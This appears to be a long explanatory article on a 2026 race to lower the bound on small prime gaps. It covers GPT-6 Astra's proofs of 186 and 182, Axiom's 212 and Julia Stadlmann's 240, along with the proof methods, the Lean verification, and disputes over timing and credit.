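OpenAI wrote in the announcement that Astra had improved "a term" in the bound, and that this term had not changed for more than 80 years. This is accurate, because log₂ X appears only to the first power in every earlier row of the table. But mathematicians had improved the bound itself in the 2010s, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had improved it only weeks before the announcement. A reader could easily conclude from OpenAI's wording that the whole bound had not changed for 80 years. Spektrum, a German science magazine, had covered the GPT-5.6 Sol improvement in late August.

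Within about two weeks there were two rounds of news about an OpenAI model and a prime gap record, and the second covered two different problems, short gaps and long gaps. 凤凰网 confused the two problems. Its article is about 186, a short-gaps result, but it lists only the long-gaps paper as a source and links to the long-gaps reasoning file when it describes how the model reached 186. The objections to OpenAI's conduct concern the short gaps. Nobody has suggested that the long-gaps paper pre-empted a mathematician who was about to publish.

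### Whether OpenAI held the result back for the launch

OpenAI published the proof on launch day. Twelve days earlier, the August rumour had predicted that an unnamed AI company would do this. If OpenAI did hold the proof back, other mathematicians kept working towards bounds it had already beaten, and anyone who heard the rumour had to choose between finishing their work properly and publishing it quickly.

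The best evidence of when the proof was ready is the date on OpenAI's paper, 30 August, which is four days before the launch and one day before Stadlmann's preprint appeared. Yet the paper describes her 240 as "independent concurrent work" and lists her paper as "Forthcoming". Either someone at OpenAI knew of her result before it was public, or someone added the reference later without changing the date. The date is only OpenAI's own statement, but both explanations suggest that the paper was largely finished by the end of August.

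Four days is a short delay in mathematics, where people routinely keep a proof for months while they check it and write it up. Stadlmann reportedly had a first version of her own proof months before she posted it. OpenAI also had to prepare Lean files and a numerical certificate, and publishing a wrong proof on such a well-known problem would deserve worse criticism than publishing late.

OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If OpenAI always meant to publish the theorem with the model, those tests may explain part of the wait for the theorem.

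The theorem didn't have to wait for the model, so that last point doesn't help OpenAI. OpenAI had published ten of Astra's results in August, while the model was still in testing, and could have posted the proof of 186 in the same way as soon as the checks were done.

theHigherGeometer would have preferred that kind of release. In the August post, the account favoured what it called the "tweet the counterexample" road, where you make the mathematics public as soon as you have it. It conceded that this is harder for a long proof, which doesn't fit in a tweet. OpenAI did use an embargo, but for journalists. If the draft they received included the prime gap results, reporters knew about 186 before number theorists did. Forlini doesn't say whether it did.

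The documents show that OpenAI published on launch day and put an earlier date on its paper. It is reasonable to infer that the company waited for the launch rather than for the checking to finish, because the rumour accurately described the plan in advance, but no email, statement or named insider confirms this.

### Whether OpenAI rushed to answer Axiom

Commenters online also thought OpenAI had rushed out its result because of Axiom. This objection is much weaker than the complaint about withholding, but the two are compatible, because a company can hold a proof for days and then release it in a hurry.

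The launch was not a response to Axiom. Axios reports that OpenAI had said earlier that week that Astra was coming soon, and OpenAI had already fixed a time and briefed journalists. At most, it brought forward the upload to GitHub, and even that is doubtful. If Axiom made its announcement around noon Eastern time, an interval of one to two hours ends close to the planned 2 p.m. launch, so OpenAI need not have changed anything.

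Feng's message to Axiom mentions GitHub but not the launch announcement. This may not mean that the proof went up first, on its own. OpenAI withdrew the announcement soon after publishing it, and the page was missing or failed to load for much of the afternoon, so GitHub would have been the obvious place to find the result, whatever order OpenAI had planned.

The paper shows no sign of being a response to Axiom. It doesn't mention 212, and it lists Stadlmann's preprint as forthcoming three days after she had posted it. A company answering a rival would probably have updated its references, or at least pointed out that it had beaten 212. OpenAI seems not to have changed the text after the end of August. It may still have rushed to upload a finished paper, but the only evidence for this is that the two announcements came close together. Exact upload times would show how close they were, but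 wouldn't explain the timing.

### Whether OpenAI used a theorem as advertising

OpenAI announced the theorem on a page that also had customer testimonials and prices, directly below a quotation from Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a briefing for reporters that day with "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence). Axios listed the prime gap result among the model's skills, along with laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. Forlini notes that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027, so it had investors to impress as well as customers.

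In August theHigherGeometer had called this sort of announcement "science by press release" and said it felt "icky". Universities also publicise their theorems. OpenAI released the proof, the code and part of the model's reasoning on the day of the announcement, all free to read, so the usual complaint that the public hears a claim before experts can examine the evidence doesn't apply well here.

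OpenAI's own description of the result was also fairly restrained, and its announcement didn't mention the twin prime conjecture. Proving the conjecture would require lowering the bound to 2, which is still a long way from 186. The press made the connection. 凤凰网 put the conjecture in its headline and called the result worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, while the summary of Mackenzie's article in Science News says that the controversy is "about the twin prime conjecture".

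People connected with the company were less careful. 凤凰网 quotes Weijie Su, whom it identifies as an OpenAI researcher, saying that he first heard of the twin prime conjecture at the age of nine and had now watched "our model" lower the bound from 246 to 186. His account omits Stadlmann's bound of 240. The article says that humans took 12 years to lower the bound from 246 to 240 and that AI took three days to lower it from 240 to 186. If the date on OpenAI's paper is right, that comparison is wrong, because OpenAI had 186 before Stadlmann published 240. Only Axiom is known to have started from her preprint.

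The more serious problem with the theorem as an advertisement is that it is a selected result. Customers will want to know how often Astra manages something like improving a famous bound, and OpenAI didn't say. On the evening before the launch, theHigherGeometer passed on gossip from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried around 500 problems to get its ten August results, a success rate of about 2 per cent. The poster called this "a lot less shiny" than an announcement that a new model had simply looked at the prime gap problem and made a huge improvement.

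The figure of 500 is second-hand hearsay about the August results, so it doesn't show how many attempts the 186 result took. A success rate of two per cent would also be remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve. But OpenAI could have stated the number of attempts in a footnote, and a theorem chosen from an unknown number of attempts is poor evidence of what a model will usually do.

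Better evidence came the next day from outside the company. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript on the website of the mathematics department at the University of California, Los Angeles, is dated 4 September. Its byline, "GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), prompted by Romyar Sharifi", names the person who prompted the model, which OpenAI's byline does not. The next possible value below 186 is 182, the width of the narrowest 39-tuple.

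## What OpenAI's proof of 186 contains and how it was checked

GPT-6 Astra proved that every admissible set of 40 shifts, or 40-tuple, has infinitely many translates that contain at least two primes. OpenAI gives an admissible 40-tuple that begins 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and ends 180, 182, 186. Its width is 186, so infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. You can check by hand that the tuple is admissible. All the shifts are even, none leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and none leaves remainder 4 on division by 5. The same kind of check works for the primes from 7 to 37 but takes longer.

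The hard part is making the sieve work with 40 shifts when Stadlmann needed 49. Fewer shifts mean fewer chances of finding a prime, so the weights must be more effective, which requires a larger region. Astra's proof follows the same broad plan as Stadlmann's, with Maynard's sieve weights, Polymath's epsilon trick and Zhang-type estimates for moduli beyond the square root of x. It differs in which divisors the weights can use, and it adds a correction term.

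### Moduli beyond the square root

Each weight is the square of a sum A(n), which runs over combinations of divisors of the shifted numbers. In OpenAI's proof, the product of the divisors in one combination can reach x^0.2743. Squaring A(n) pairs these combinations and gives moduli as large as x^0.5486. Moduli of this size are not a problem when the proof adds up the total weight, because that only requires counting whole numbers, but they are too large for the available estimates for sums over primes.

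So for the primes the proof replaces A² with something smaller. Let B(n) be a second sum that uses only divisor products up to x^0.2499 and approximates A(n) when a chosen shifted number is prime. Then

A² = 2AB − B² + (A − B)².

The epsilon trick is to drop the last term, which is never negative, leaving a lower bound that involves only AB and B². The moduli from B² stay below x^0.4998, where the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem applies, but those from AB go up to x^0.5242 and need the newer estimates.

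Those estimates apply only to densely divisible moduli, which have a divisor close to any size you choose. Doubly and triply densely divisible moduli also have such divisors that are themselves densely divisible. Stricter conditions allow estimates with larger exponents. Polymath's estimates for singly and doubly densely divisible moduli reach exponents of about 0.5185 and 0.5214. An estimate for triply densely divisible moduli, adapted from Stadlmann's 2025 paper, reaches 0.525. Stadlmann proved it for smooth moduli and indicated how to extend it, and an appendix to OpenAI's paper works out the extension.

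The bound of 186 therefore relies on Stadlmann's earlier work at the top of the range, even though Astra's proof does not use her paper on 240.

### Conditions on individual primes

Apart from a negligible factor, each modulus in the AB sum is Q, the least common multiple of a product of divisors D from A and a product of divisors E from B. One test for triple dense divisibility is that, for every prime factor p of Q above a small threshold Y, p³ is at most Y times the product of Q's smaller prime factors. Q can therefore have a large prime factor if the product of its smaller ones is large enough. For example, a prime factor of size x^0.05 needs smaller ones whose product is at least about x^0.15/Y.

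The trouble is that the weights restrict D and E separately, and any permitted D can meet any permitted E. Astra's main new step gives one condition on D and another on E that together guarantee the test for Q. It splits p³ between them:

1. Choose two functions f and g that never decrease, with f(p) · g(p) = p³.
2. Require that f(p), times the product of D's prime factors from p upwards, is at most some limit a.
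3. Require that g(p), times the corresponding product for E, is at most some limit b.

Multiplying these two inequalities shows that p³ times the product of Q's prime factors from p upwards is at most ab. The limits are chosen so that ab is at most XY, where X is the size above which the moduli need the stronger estimate. Since Q is larger than X, dividing by this product of prime factors gives the inequality that the test requires. This step takes about a dozen lines in OpenAI's proof, and a number theorist can follow it without a computer.

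In 2014, according to OpenAI's paper, the Polymath project proposed using densely divisible moduli to enlarge the region, but expected the integrals to be hard to evaluate with around 50 variables.

Stadlmann had dealt with unsuitable moduli by relaxing the conditions in the estimates. Astra mostly kept the published conditions and designed the weights to satisfy them.

Astra's function F also uses more information about each divisor. In Maynard's and Stadlmann's proofs, F depends only on the size of each divisor, so a divisor of size x^0.1 counts as large in Stadlmann's region even if it is a harmless product of many small primes. Astra's F depends on the larger prime factors individually and on the combined size of the smaller ones, so it can treat a product of small primes differently from a single large prime. This is probably a large part of why Astra's region can be bigger.

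### Recovering part of what the epsilon trick discards

Dropping (A − B)² wastes something, and Astra's proof gets part of it back. For any C,

(A − B)² ≥ 2(A − B)C − C²,

because the left side minus the right side is (A − B − C)². If C is close to A − B but easier to evaluate, little is lost. The proof builds C from divisor products up to x^0.251. This raises the largest mixed modulus to x^0.5253, just past the 0.525 where the estimates for primes stop.

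To cover the remaining 0.0003, Astra's proof borrows a function that Stadlmann built with Harman's sieve in her 2025 paper. The function equals 1 at primes and is zero or negative elsewhere. Its total is only 1/50,000 smaller than the primes' total, and it is evenly spread up to exponent 0.5253. Its negative values create an extra error, which the proof bounds with a separate sieve.

OpenAI's footnotes correct several details in the construction of this function, including an ordering condition that did not belong in one of Stadlmann's lemmas, but the function is unchanged. The corrections suggest that Astra worked through Stadlmann's argument closely instead of just quoting its conclusion.

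### The computation and its margin

As in the earlier proofs, the last step is to find a function F for which a ratio exceeds 1. Stadlmann used polynomials, while Astra used a step function with rational values, which turns the integrals into very large but finite sums.

Working directly on the permitted region would be impractical, because whether a point belongs to it depends on all its larger prime factors. The proof first uses a larger, simpler region, which limits only the total size of the divisors and the largest prime factor in each, and where the ratio is more than 1.0002. It then removes the part that violates the conditions on primes, and shows that this lowers the ratio by at most about 0.00018. The final ratio exceeds 1 by more than 1/50,000.

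Such a thin margin leaves little room for mistakes in the numerical work, though it is not a flaw in the argument. The argument for 40 shifts would fail if the losses exceeded the proof's estimate by just 0.003 per cent of the total weight.

### How Axiom reached 212

Axiom's proof stays much closer to Stadlmann's. In *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, Charton, Hong and colleagues (2026) credit her with the analytic ideas and say they optimised her method using numerical experiments on a computing cluster. The draft has nine named authors, and its introduction doesn't mention AxiomProver, the system Axiom credited in its announcement.

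They lowered the threshold for a large coordinate from 0.028 to 0.0164. They also replaced Stadlmann's two round caps with ten, which rise from 0.1554 for one large coordinate to 0.2162 for ten or more. A point can now have up to 13 large coordinates instead of six. Checking by hand that the prime factors can always be sorted into suitable piles is therefore impractical, so a computer checked 455 cases in exact arithmetic, covering every combination of counts under five conditions.

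Charton and colleagues also filled in a step that Stadlmann had left implicit. For moduli just below x^(1/2), one of her piles formally has a negative capacity, so they handled these moduli with a separate argument.

The draft shows signs of haste, as hers does. One calculation uses values for two parameters that differ from those in the table of final choices, although the total is the same.

| | Proof of 240 | Proof of 212 | Proof of 186 |
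|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of divisors in one combination | x^0.2605 | x^0.265 | x^0.2743 |
| Largest modulus in the sums over primes | x^0.506 | x^0.514 | x^0.5253 |
| Limits on large factors | Caps on the sum of large coordinates | The same, with more caps | Conditions on individual primes |
| Ratio, which must exceed 1 | Not given | 1.0011 | More than 1.00002 |

Most of Axiom's gain came from better parameters. This supports Stadlmann's statement that her method could give a much better bound than 240. Reducing the number of shifts from 45 to 40 took new ideas.

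### The bounds after 240

Two more proofs followed within a day. Zhao Song and Song Yue submitted *Bounded Gaps Between Primes: An Upper Bound of 236* (2026) to a cryptography preprint server on 4 September, and it was approved five days later. By then three smaller bounds were public. Their abstract traces the record only to Stadlmann's 240 and mentions none of the three. It doesn't describe a method or say whether they used AI.

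The other was the proof of 182 that Romyar Sharifi obtained by prompting GPT-6 Astra. Its main paper, *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026), reuses the framework of the 186 proof and describes F with 726 rational coefficients. Two companion papers supply new equidistribution estimates. The surplus over the required value is 0.000277 before corrections, which reduce it by at most 0.000211.

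| Bound | Shifts | Who | Date | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 50 | Polymath | April 2014 | Open collaboration and a large computation |
| 240 | 49 | Stadlmann | 31 August 2026 | Her own program, reportedly without AI |
| 236 | 48 | Song and Yue | 4 September 2026 | Not stated in the abstract |
| 212 | 45 | Charton and colleagues, for Axiom | 3 September 2026 | Stadlmann's method and a computing cluster |
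| 186 | 40 | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 (paper dated 30 August) | GPT-6 Astra |
| 182 | 39 | Romyar Sharifi | 4 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

Each bound is the width of the narrowest admissible tuple with that number of shifts.

### What the Lean build establishes

OpenAI put the formal proof in a public repository called PrimeGaps186. It contains about 10 MB of Lean code and a Python program for the numerical work. According to the repository's notes, the Lean build passed without errors or warnings.

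What Lean accepted is a conditional theorem. OpenAI lists two kinds of assumption:

- **Exponential sums.** These are bounds on sums over finite fields that come from Pierre Deligne's work on the Riemann hypothesis for such fields, which is a different theorem from the classical Riemann hypothesis. They are standard published results, and number theorists have relied on them for decades.
- **Numerical bounds.** These cover the integrals and the related limits that make the final ratio exceed 1. The Python program checks them with interval arithmetic, in which every quantity comes with a lower and an upper limit that enclose its true value.

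The list does not include the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem or the equidistribution estimates of Polymath and Stadlmann. If the list is complete, the Lean code proves all of these, which would explain much of its length. The check would also be unusually valuable, because such estimates have long, technical proofs that are slow to verify by hand.

The same notes record "No independent human semantic review." In a semantic review, a person checks that the formal definitions and statements express the intended mathematics, which Lean can't do.

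The main thing to check in this proof is whether the numerical assumptions in the Lean file match what the Python program computes. Suppose one of those assumptions described an integral over slightly the wrong region and was false as a result. Lean would still accept the theorem, because anything follows from a false assumption, and the Python program could evaluate the correct integral and report success. To rule this out, someone has to compare the assumptions with the program. That takes patience, but it's far less work than reading 10 MB of code, since the reviewer can skip the proofs and read only the definitions and statements.

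OpenAI also noted that it had not established how many times "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step, appears in whole files. In August, by contrast, the repository for the company's ten earlier results gave a count of zero (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The missing count is probably harmless, because Lean normally issues a warning when a proof uses "sorry" and this build had no warnings. Anyone with the files can also use Lean to list what the final theorem depends on.

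Sharifi's proof of 182 has a similar conditional check. *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* lists numerical and finite-field assumptions like those for 186, and one additional gap, a proposition on Fourier analysis that remains outside the formal proof.

None of this is a good reason to doubt that 186 is correct, because the remaining assumptions are either well-established theorems or calculations that anyone can rerun. But Lean checked only the reasoning from those assumptions to the theorem, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the formal wording when the company published it.

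### Axiom's formalization of 246

Axiom made nearly the opposite choices when it formalized the 246 bound earlier that summer. In *A unified blueprint of the works of James Maynard and Polymath8b*, Chen, Hariharan and colleagues (2026) assume only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. They prove the numerical inequality for 50 shifts by exact computation within the formal proof, so readers don't have to trust a separate program.

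Axiom began with this blueprint, a human-readable document of about 150 pages. Its seven authors split the argument into small statements and linked them to the corresponding Lean code. They required each definition to introduce one object, each lemma to have one conclusion, and every proof to list the earlier results it uses. A single treatment covers both Maynard's bound of 600 and Polymath's bound of 246, whose proofs differ mainly in the number of shifts and the shape of the region.

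AxiomProver then wrote the Lean proofs, building on Lean's main mathematical library and on Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao's project on the prime number theorem. Aanegola and colleagues reviewed the code and organised it into a library called PrimeGapsLib.

Axiom's task was easier because the 246 bound was twelve years old and specialists had already read its proof, so the team knew exactly what the formal statements should mean. Astra had to find a new proof as well as formalize it, and OpenAI's code also appears to cover much harder estimates. But Axiom's formalization is the better model for how to publish a formal proof, because readers can look up a particular step in the blueprint and follow a link to the code.

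### Whether a proof nobody reads is worthless

On the day of the launch, one online commenter called the 186 result worthless because its proof was 10 MB of Lean that no mathematician would ever read. The commenter later conceded that the proof was very likely correct, but argued that only another language model could build on it.

OpenAI's proof includes a 39-page paper written for mathematicians as well as the Lean code. The paper has an outline, numbered lemmas and references. It's difficult to read, and the coefficients and many of the numerical details are in a separate certificate, but someone who wants to understand the argument can start with the paper and let a computer check the Lean code. The size of the code doesn't suggest padding, since Axiom's library for the much simpler 246 proof is about 4 MB by another commenter's count.

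A better version of the complaint is that the proof offers little insight for its length. Much of it consists of tables, parameters and bounds on small losses, which don't explain why 40 shifts should be enough when the next day's proof needed only 39. Another commenter compared OpenAI's proof with Paolo Ruffini's 1799 argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Ruffini took about 500 pages, and mathematicians now learn the result from Évariste Galois's far shorter and more general theory.

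The comparison with Ruffini also supports the other side. His proof had a gap, and few of his contemporaries could follow it well enough to judge whether he was right. A computer check removes most of that uncertainty before anyone simplifies the proof. It also makes the proof easier to simplify, because a mathematician who replaces a clumsy lemma can rerun the check to see whether the theorem still follows.

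Others simplified the hardest estimates in Zhang's work on prime gaps, and Maynard's later proof didn't need them. If later work similarly simplifies or replaces parts of the proof of 186, the short argument that splits p³ between two sets of divisors is the part most likely to remain, because it doesn't depend on the tables or on the number 40.

The first reuse took only a day, but it partly supports the commenter's prediction, because Astra itself wrote the proof of 182. That paper is noticeably easier to read than OpenAI's. It opens by explaining why an inequality between two sums proves something about primes, and it gives the reason for each step before the details. Astra, which had also written the first version, wrote this one at a mathematician's request.

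## Who deserves credit for the new bounds

Romyar Sharifi's byline on the proof of the 182 bound credits both the model and the person who prompted it. But most of the argument over credit was about Julia Stadlmann, and it conflated three questions: who first improved on the bound of 246, whose ideas the later proofs used, and who holds the lowest bound.

### Who first improved on 246

Stadlmann deserves credit for the first bound below 246, because priority usually goes to whoever first publishes a full proof, and nobody else had published such a bound by 31 August. Mathematicians also credit an independent proof that appears almost at the same time, so OpenAI gets some credit for going below 246 too, though Stadlmann keeps priority.

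Stadlmann hadn't yet posted her code or the coefficients of her function F, so you could object that her proof wasn't complete. That matters less now, because anyone who accepts Axiom's bound of 212 has to accept her 240. Removing shifts from an admissible set leaves an admissible set, so if every admissible set of 45 shifts gives two primes infinitely often, every admissible set of 49 does too. An error in Stadlmann's program could still mean that she wasn't the first to prove the bound, but an error seems unlikely, since Axiom made her method work with four fewer shifts.

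It is harder to tell who first had a proof in private, and by custom this doesn't affect who gets credit. If the second-hand reports that Stadlmann had a proof by the summer are right, she was probably first in private too. The evidence for OpenAI is the date on its paper, 30 August, and the rumour of 22 August. The rumour could have been about Anthropic, since 梦晨 notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.1 in the same week as GPT-6 Astra.

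### Whose ideas the later proofs used

The mathematics behind Axiom's bound of 212 is mostly Stadlmann's, and Axiom's researchers were open about it. Charton and colleagues name her result in the first sentence of their abstract. They write that she "broke the barrier" by changing the shape of the region, and that "The analytic ideas behind Theorem 1.1 originated from Stadlmann." An appendix gives sources for nine components of the proof, and all nine entries cite her preprint. The team lists three improvements of its own, but says that for one of them it only carried out her reformulation.

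The draft also seems to preserve an early stage of the work. One proof in it refers to only two caps on the large coordinates, although the final version has ten. In Stadlmann's units, those two caps are 0.155 and 0.17, while hers were 0.15 and 0.17. Axiom apparently started close to her parameters and adjusted them from there.

Much of the computing power probably went into that adjustment. Axiom used polynomials of degree up to 21, the same limit that Stadlmann gives in her introduction, so it didn't get to 212 by raising the degree. This supports the unnamed mathematicians in Kowal's article who thought Stadlmann could have come close to 212 herself with more time and better computers.

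AI may have had a smaller part in the 212 result than the publicity suggested. Kowal wrote that the researchers had built Stadlmann's ideas into a theorem-proving system, but the only job the paper describes for AxiomProver is writing a Lean certificate for the final deduction. The certificate takes as hypotheses the five equidistribution estimates and the numerical inequality, which came from Stadlmann's analysis and Axiom's computing cluster.

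As written, OpenAI's argument for 40 shifts depends on Stadlmann's 2025 article, and the company cites more than a dozen of its numbered lemmas. OpenAI acknowledges this by naming her in the abstract, next to Polymath. It cites her 2026 preprint only for its result.

Other people contributed to the proof but got no attention in the news. Astra's main new step relies on a test for triple dense divisibility that OpenAI credits to G. Sarajian and A. Weingartner, who published it in the *Journal of Number Theory* in 2026. When OpenAI wrote that "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra", it was crediting the model with the new construction and the write-up, not with inventing the tools.

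### Who holds the lowest bound

The lowest bound from that week is 182, from the manuscripts that Sharifi posted under the title *Prime gaps at most 182*. A model trained by OpenAI wrote the proof at Sharifi's request. Mathematicians have no settled rule for dividing credit among OpenAI, the model and Sharifi, but readers can at least see from his byline who did what.

OpenAI's record lasted about a day, less time than Stadlmann's. Sharifi beat it with a proof that reuses OpenAI's framework, and there is no sign that anyone thought he had treated OpenAI badly. Beating a record quickly with the help of published work is not wrong in itself. If OpenAI or Axiom wronged Stadlmann, it must be because of what they knew, what they held back, or how they dealt with someone whose work was unfinished.

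### What OpenAI knew about the 240 proof

On launch day, an online reader pointed out that OpenAI's references include Stadlmann's 2025 article but list her new paper as "Forthcoming". Both observations are correct. Reference 19 is the 2025 article, and reference 20 is "Bounded gaps between primes", the exact title of the preprint.

The paper is dated 30 August, a day before the preprint appeared, so someone at OpenAI may have learned about the proof privately. Or someone may have added the reference later without changing the date, and "Forthcoming" may have meant only that no journal had published the preprint yet.

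The rest of the bibliography makes it more likely that OpenAI knew of the result privately. OpenAI gives preprint numbers for four other works, including Stadlmann's 2025 article, and would presumably have given one for the new paper if one had existed. The company's launch page treated her result as already public, while its own paper still had the older wording.

OpenAI probably knew by the end of August that Stadlmann had a proof of the bound 240 and was about to publish it. It may have known for only a few hours. The reference doesn't show that anyone there had read her manuscript, and knowing the number 240 would not have helped anyone prove the bound 186.

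Kowal and 梦晨 both report that Stadlmann had in turn heard about OpenAI's work. Specialists who knew both sides may have told her, or she and OpenAI may have been in direct contact. If the company told her what it had and when it planned to publish, it gave her a fair chance to go first. If it learned that an early-career mathematician was hurrying out a weaker result and stayed silent, the complaint against it is much stronger. A dated email or a plain statement from either side would settle the matter.

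### The case that Stadlmann was treated unfairly

On this view, because of the rumour, Stadlmann had to publish a weaker result early after about two years of work, and she lost the chance to publish the strong result her method could give. Within three days, two companies with far more computing power had beaten the result she published.

The dates don't support that last step. OpenAI was going to launch Astra at about the same time whatever she did. If she had kept working, OpenAI would have announced 186 before she published anything. The leak kept her from finishing her paper, but it is probably also the reason she was the first to improve on 246.

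This also complicates the objection to OpenAI's delay. theHigherGeometer wanted AI companies to release mathematics as soon as they had it. If OpenAI had done that, and the proof was ready before 31 August, it would have been the first to get below 246, and Stadlmann's 240 would never have been a record. But she would have known the number to beat and how OpenAI had reached it, and she could have finished the general version of her paper without racing anyone. Still, for someone early in her career, being the first to improve the bound in twelve years may well be worth more than that.

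Axiom did beat Stadlmann to the follow-up improvements. Someone who introduces a new method can normally expect to get some of the easier improvements from it, and she had designed hers with those in mind.

The complaint about computing power also fits Axiom better than OpenAI. Axiom took Stadlmann's method and searched for better parameters on a cluster. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing its proof took, but Astra needed a different construction to get down to 40 shifts, which running her program for longer would not have produced.

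### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the rumour was public nine days before Stadlmann's preprint, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI copied her. This is useful evidence, but a rumour about an unnamed company can't show that OpenAI had this particular proof on 22 August. The mathematics is better evidence, because Astra extended the region in a different way and didn't use the relaxed estimates that Stadlmann's proof depends on. The three days between the two papers prove little either way. Astra produced the proof of 182 within about a day of OpenAI's release, so it would have had time to build on Stadlmann's proof.

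Kowal adds that OpenAI's work on long gaps led it to short ones. If so, the company chose the problem for its own reasons and not because of Stadlmann. But the only source he names is the paper on 186, and OpenAI doesn't explain in that paper's introduction why it chose the problem.

Independent discovery is also common in mathematics. Maynard and Tao, for example, found the Maynard–Tao method independently. People who learn of an overlapping result before publishing often contact the other side, and the two may agree to post on the same day so that neither loses credit. OpenAI could have proposed this if it knew about the 240 proof by 30 August. No published account mentions such an offer, though one may have been made privately.

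Finally, OpenAI cited her, and the paper's citations are accurate and fairly generous, crediting the 2025 article exactly where the proof uses it. On the launch page, which far more people read, her name is in a footnote. These citations are enough to answer a charge of plagiarism. One online commenter assumed at first that OpenAI had built directly on the 240 proof, but the references show that it had not. Most of the criticism, however, was about the timing of the announcement and the pressure it put on other people, which the citations don't address.

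### What the participants said

In her paper, Stadlmann attributed the small size of her improvement only to limited time and resources. She reportedly also said, more pointedly, that she could not compete with a company's computing power. Even if the report is accurate, that remark is about resources and does not accuse OpenAI of taking her ideas.

According to 梦晨, Maynard, her doctoral supervisor, singled out her skill with computation. He is hardly neutral, but his comment adds to Axiom's acknowledgement, which credits her with the analytic ideas. She also developed the method for integrating over a complicated region in 49 variables.

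Tao, again according to 梦晨, called the paper an outstanding effort in the spirit of the original Polymath argument. Since Tao proposed the Polymath project, this is a strong endorsement of her place in the work that lowered the bound from 4,680 to 246. He was much more critical of the companies, though he objected to the race as a whole and did not single out OpenAI. theHigherGeometer repeated his phrase "unedifying spectacle" with approval and noted that he had mentioned a third company besides OpenAI and Axiom.

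OpenAI's formal position is the phrase "independent concurrent work". Weijie Su's post didn't mention the bound of 240, which made it sound as if OpenAI had broken the twelve-year record. The post was a personal reaction, though, and 凤凰网 says he had taken part in internal testing of Astra. Ken Ono, whose excitement the same article quotes, co-wrote the 212 paper with eight others.

### Why OpenAI drew more criticism than Axiom

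In the summary of the Science News article, Mackenzie put OpenAI "at the center of another controversy". The headline ends with "Then AI came for it", where "it" is Stadlmann's record. That order of events fits Axiom much better than OpenAI, whose paper is dated before Stadlmann's.

| | OpenAI | Axiom | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published proof | 186, on 3 September | 212, on 3 September | None known |
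| Result dates from before the 240 preprint | Probably | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Use of the 240 preprint | Cited for its result | Basis of the whole proof | Unknown |
| Use of Stadlmann's 2025 article | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Credit to her | Named in the abstract of the paper and a footnote on the launch page | First sentence of the abstract, then throughout | None known |
| Signs of waiting for a product launch | Yes | No | Unknown |

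Critics had good reasons to treat the two companies differently. Axiom published as soon as it had something to report, in a document marked as a preliminary draft, so nobody wasted weeks trying to reach a bound that Axiom had already passed. OpenAI apparently held back a finished result until it had a product to sell. Axiom also said on the first page whose ideas it had used.

OpenAI also had a lower number and a larger audience than Axiom. If OpenAI had published nothing that day, Axiom's announcement might have drawn most of the attention, and probably more of the criticism.

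If the complaint is about taking over someone's unfinished work, it applies more strongly to Axiom. People rushed to improve Yitang Zhang's bound in 2013, but his paper had left that as an open problem. Stadlmann presented her result as unfinished because she believed her method could give much more and had stopped only when she ran short of time and resources. Axiom's team read this, had the resources, and published the improvement three days later.

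Axiom broke no rule, since anyone may build on a posted preprint. But many mathematicians would have written to Stadlmann first, and some would have suggested a joint paper. Charton and colleagues thank more than 30 people in their acknowledgements, but not Stadlmann, which suggests that they didn't consult her, although they may have had contact that they didn't mention. Axiom could reply that it was under the same pressure as she was. If it had waited one more day to ask, 212 would no longer have been a record.

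That defence is reasonable, but it applies only to the announcement. Axiom could have invited Stadlmann to join the final version when it posted the bound, and it still can, because the paper is a draft.

Anthropic is the hardest of the three to judge. Commenters thought it had a similar result, but the only figure in the press, 260, is almost certainly wrong. It launched a new model that week, so it had the same incentive as OpenAI to hold back a theorem for the launch. If Anthropic had no bound below 246, it did nothing to Stadlmann. If it had one and never released the proof, the complaint about withholding applies to it even more strongly than to OpenAI, which at least published.

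## Tao's argument that racing for records harms mathematics

Terence Tao thought a race for the lowest bound was bad for mathematics whoever won it, because it produces bounds faster than people can learn anything from them. His objection did not depend on how OpenAI, Axiom and Anthropic had treated Stadlmann.

### What Tao wrote from 3 to 8 September

On the morning of 3 September, more than three hours before he posted about prime gaps, Tao (2026) wrote about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down and was still open that day. He said an answer would not transform weather forecasting, because people who simulate fluids on computers already know what their methods can and can't do. Until recently he had expected AI to help solve the problem in a way that also prepared the next round of progress. Now he worried that an AI-generated solution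 might appear that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

That afternoon he called the contest over prime gaps an "unedifying spectacle", a phrase that theHigherGeometer quoted two hours later. On 5 September he explained how he thought such contests would harm mathematics, in two posts that 梦晨 summarised in Chinese. He imagined that today's AI companies had existed in 2005. The same evening, Tao (2026) suggested that companies stop racing to announce solutions and instead "be the first to announce a new mathematical insight". On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) also warned about rumours and secrecy.

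### An AI race in 2005

Tao's story starts with the publication of the GPY method. The companies in the story care about benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare their models, and treat the bound on prime gaps as another one.

| Year | What happened | What Tao imagined |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | The GPY method just fails to give a finite bound | Within a month, companies spend millions of dollars on computing, lower the bound to the low hundreds, get stuck and move on |
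| About 2010 | Nobody has a finite bound | The few mathematicians left in the field find the idea behind Maynard's sieve in hundreds of pages of AI output, and keep it secret |
| 2012 | Nobody has a finite bound | Even with the newest AI, they can't prove the twin prime conjecture, and they give up without publishing |
| 2013 | Zhang proves the first finite bound, and Maynard finds his sieve | Zhang is working in a sandwich shop, and Maynard has moved to another subject |
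| 2026 | Stadlmann proves 240 | "???" |

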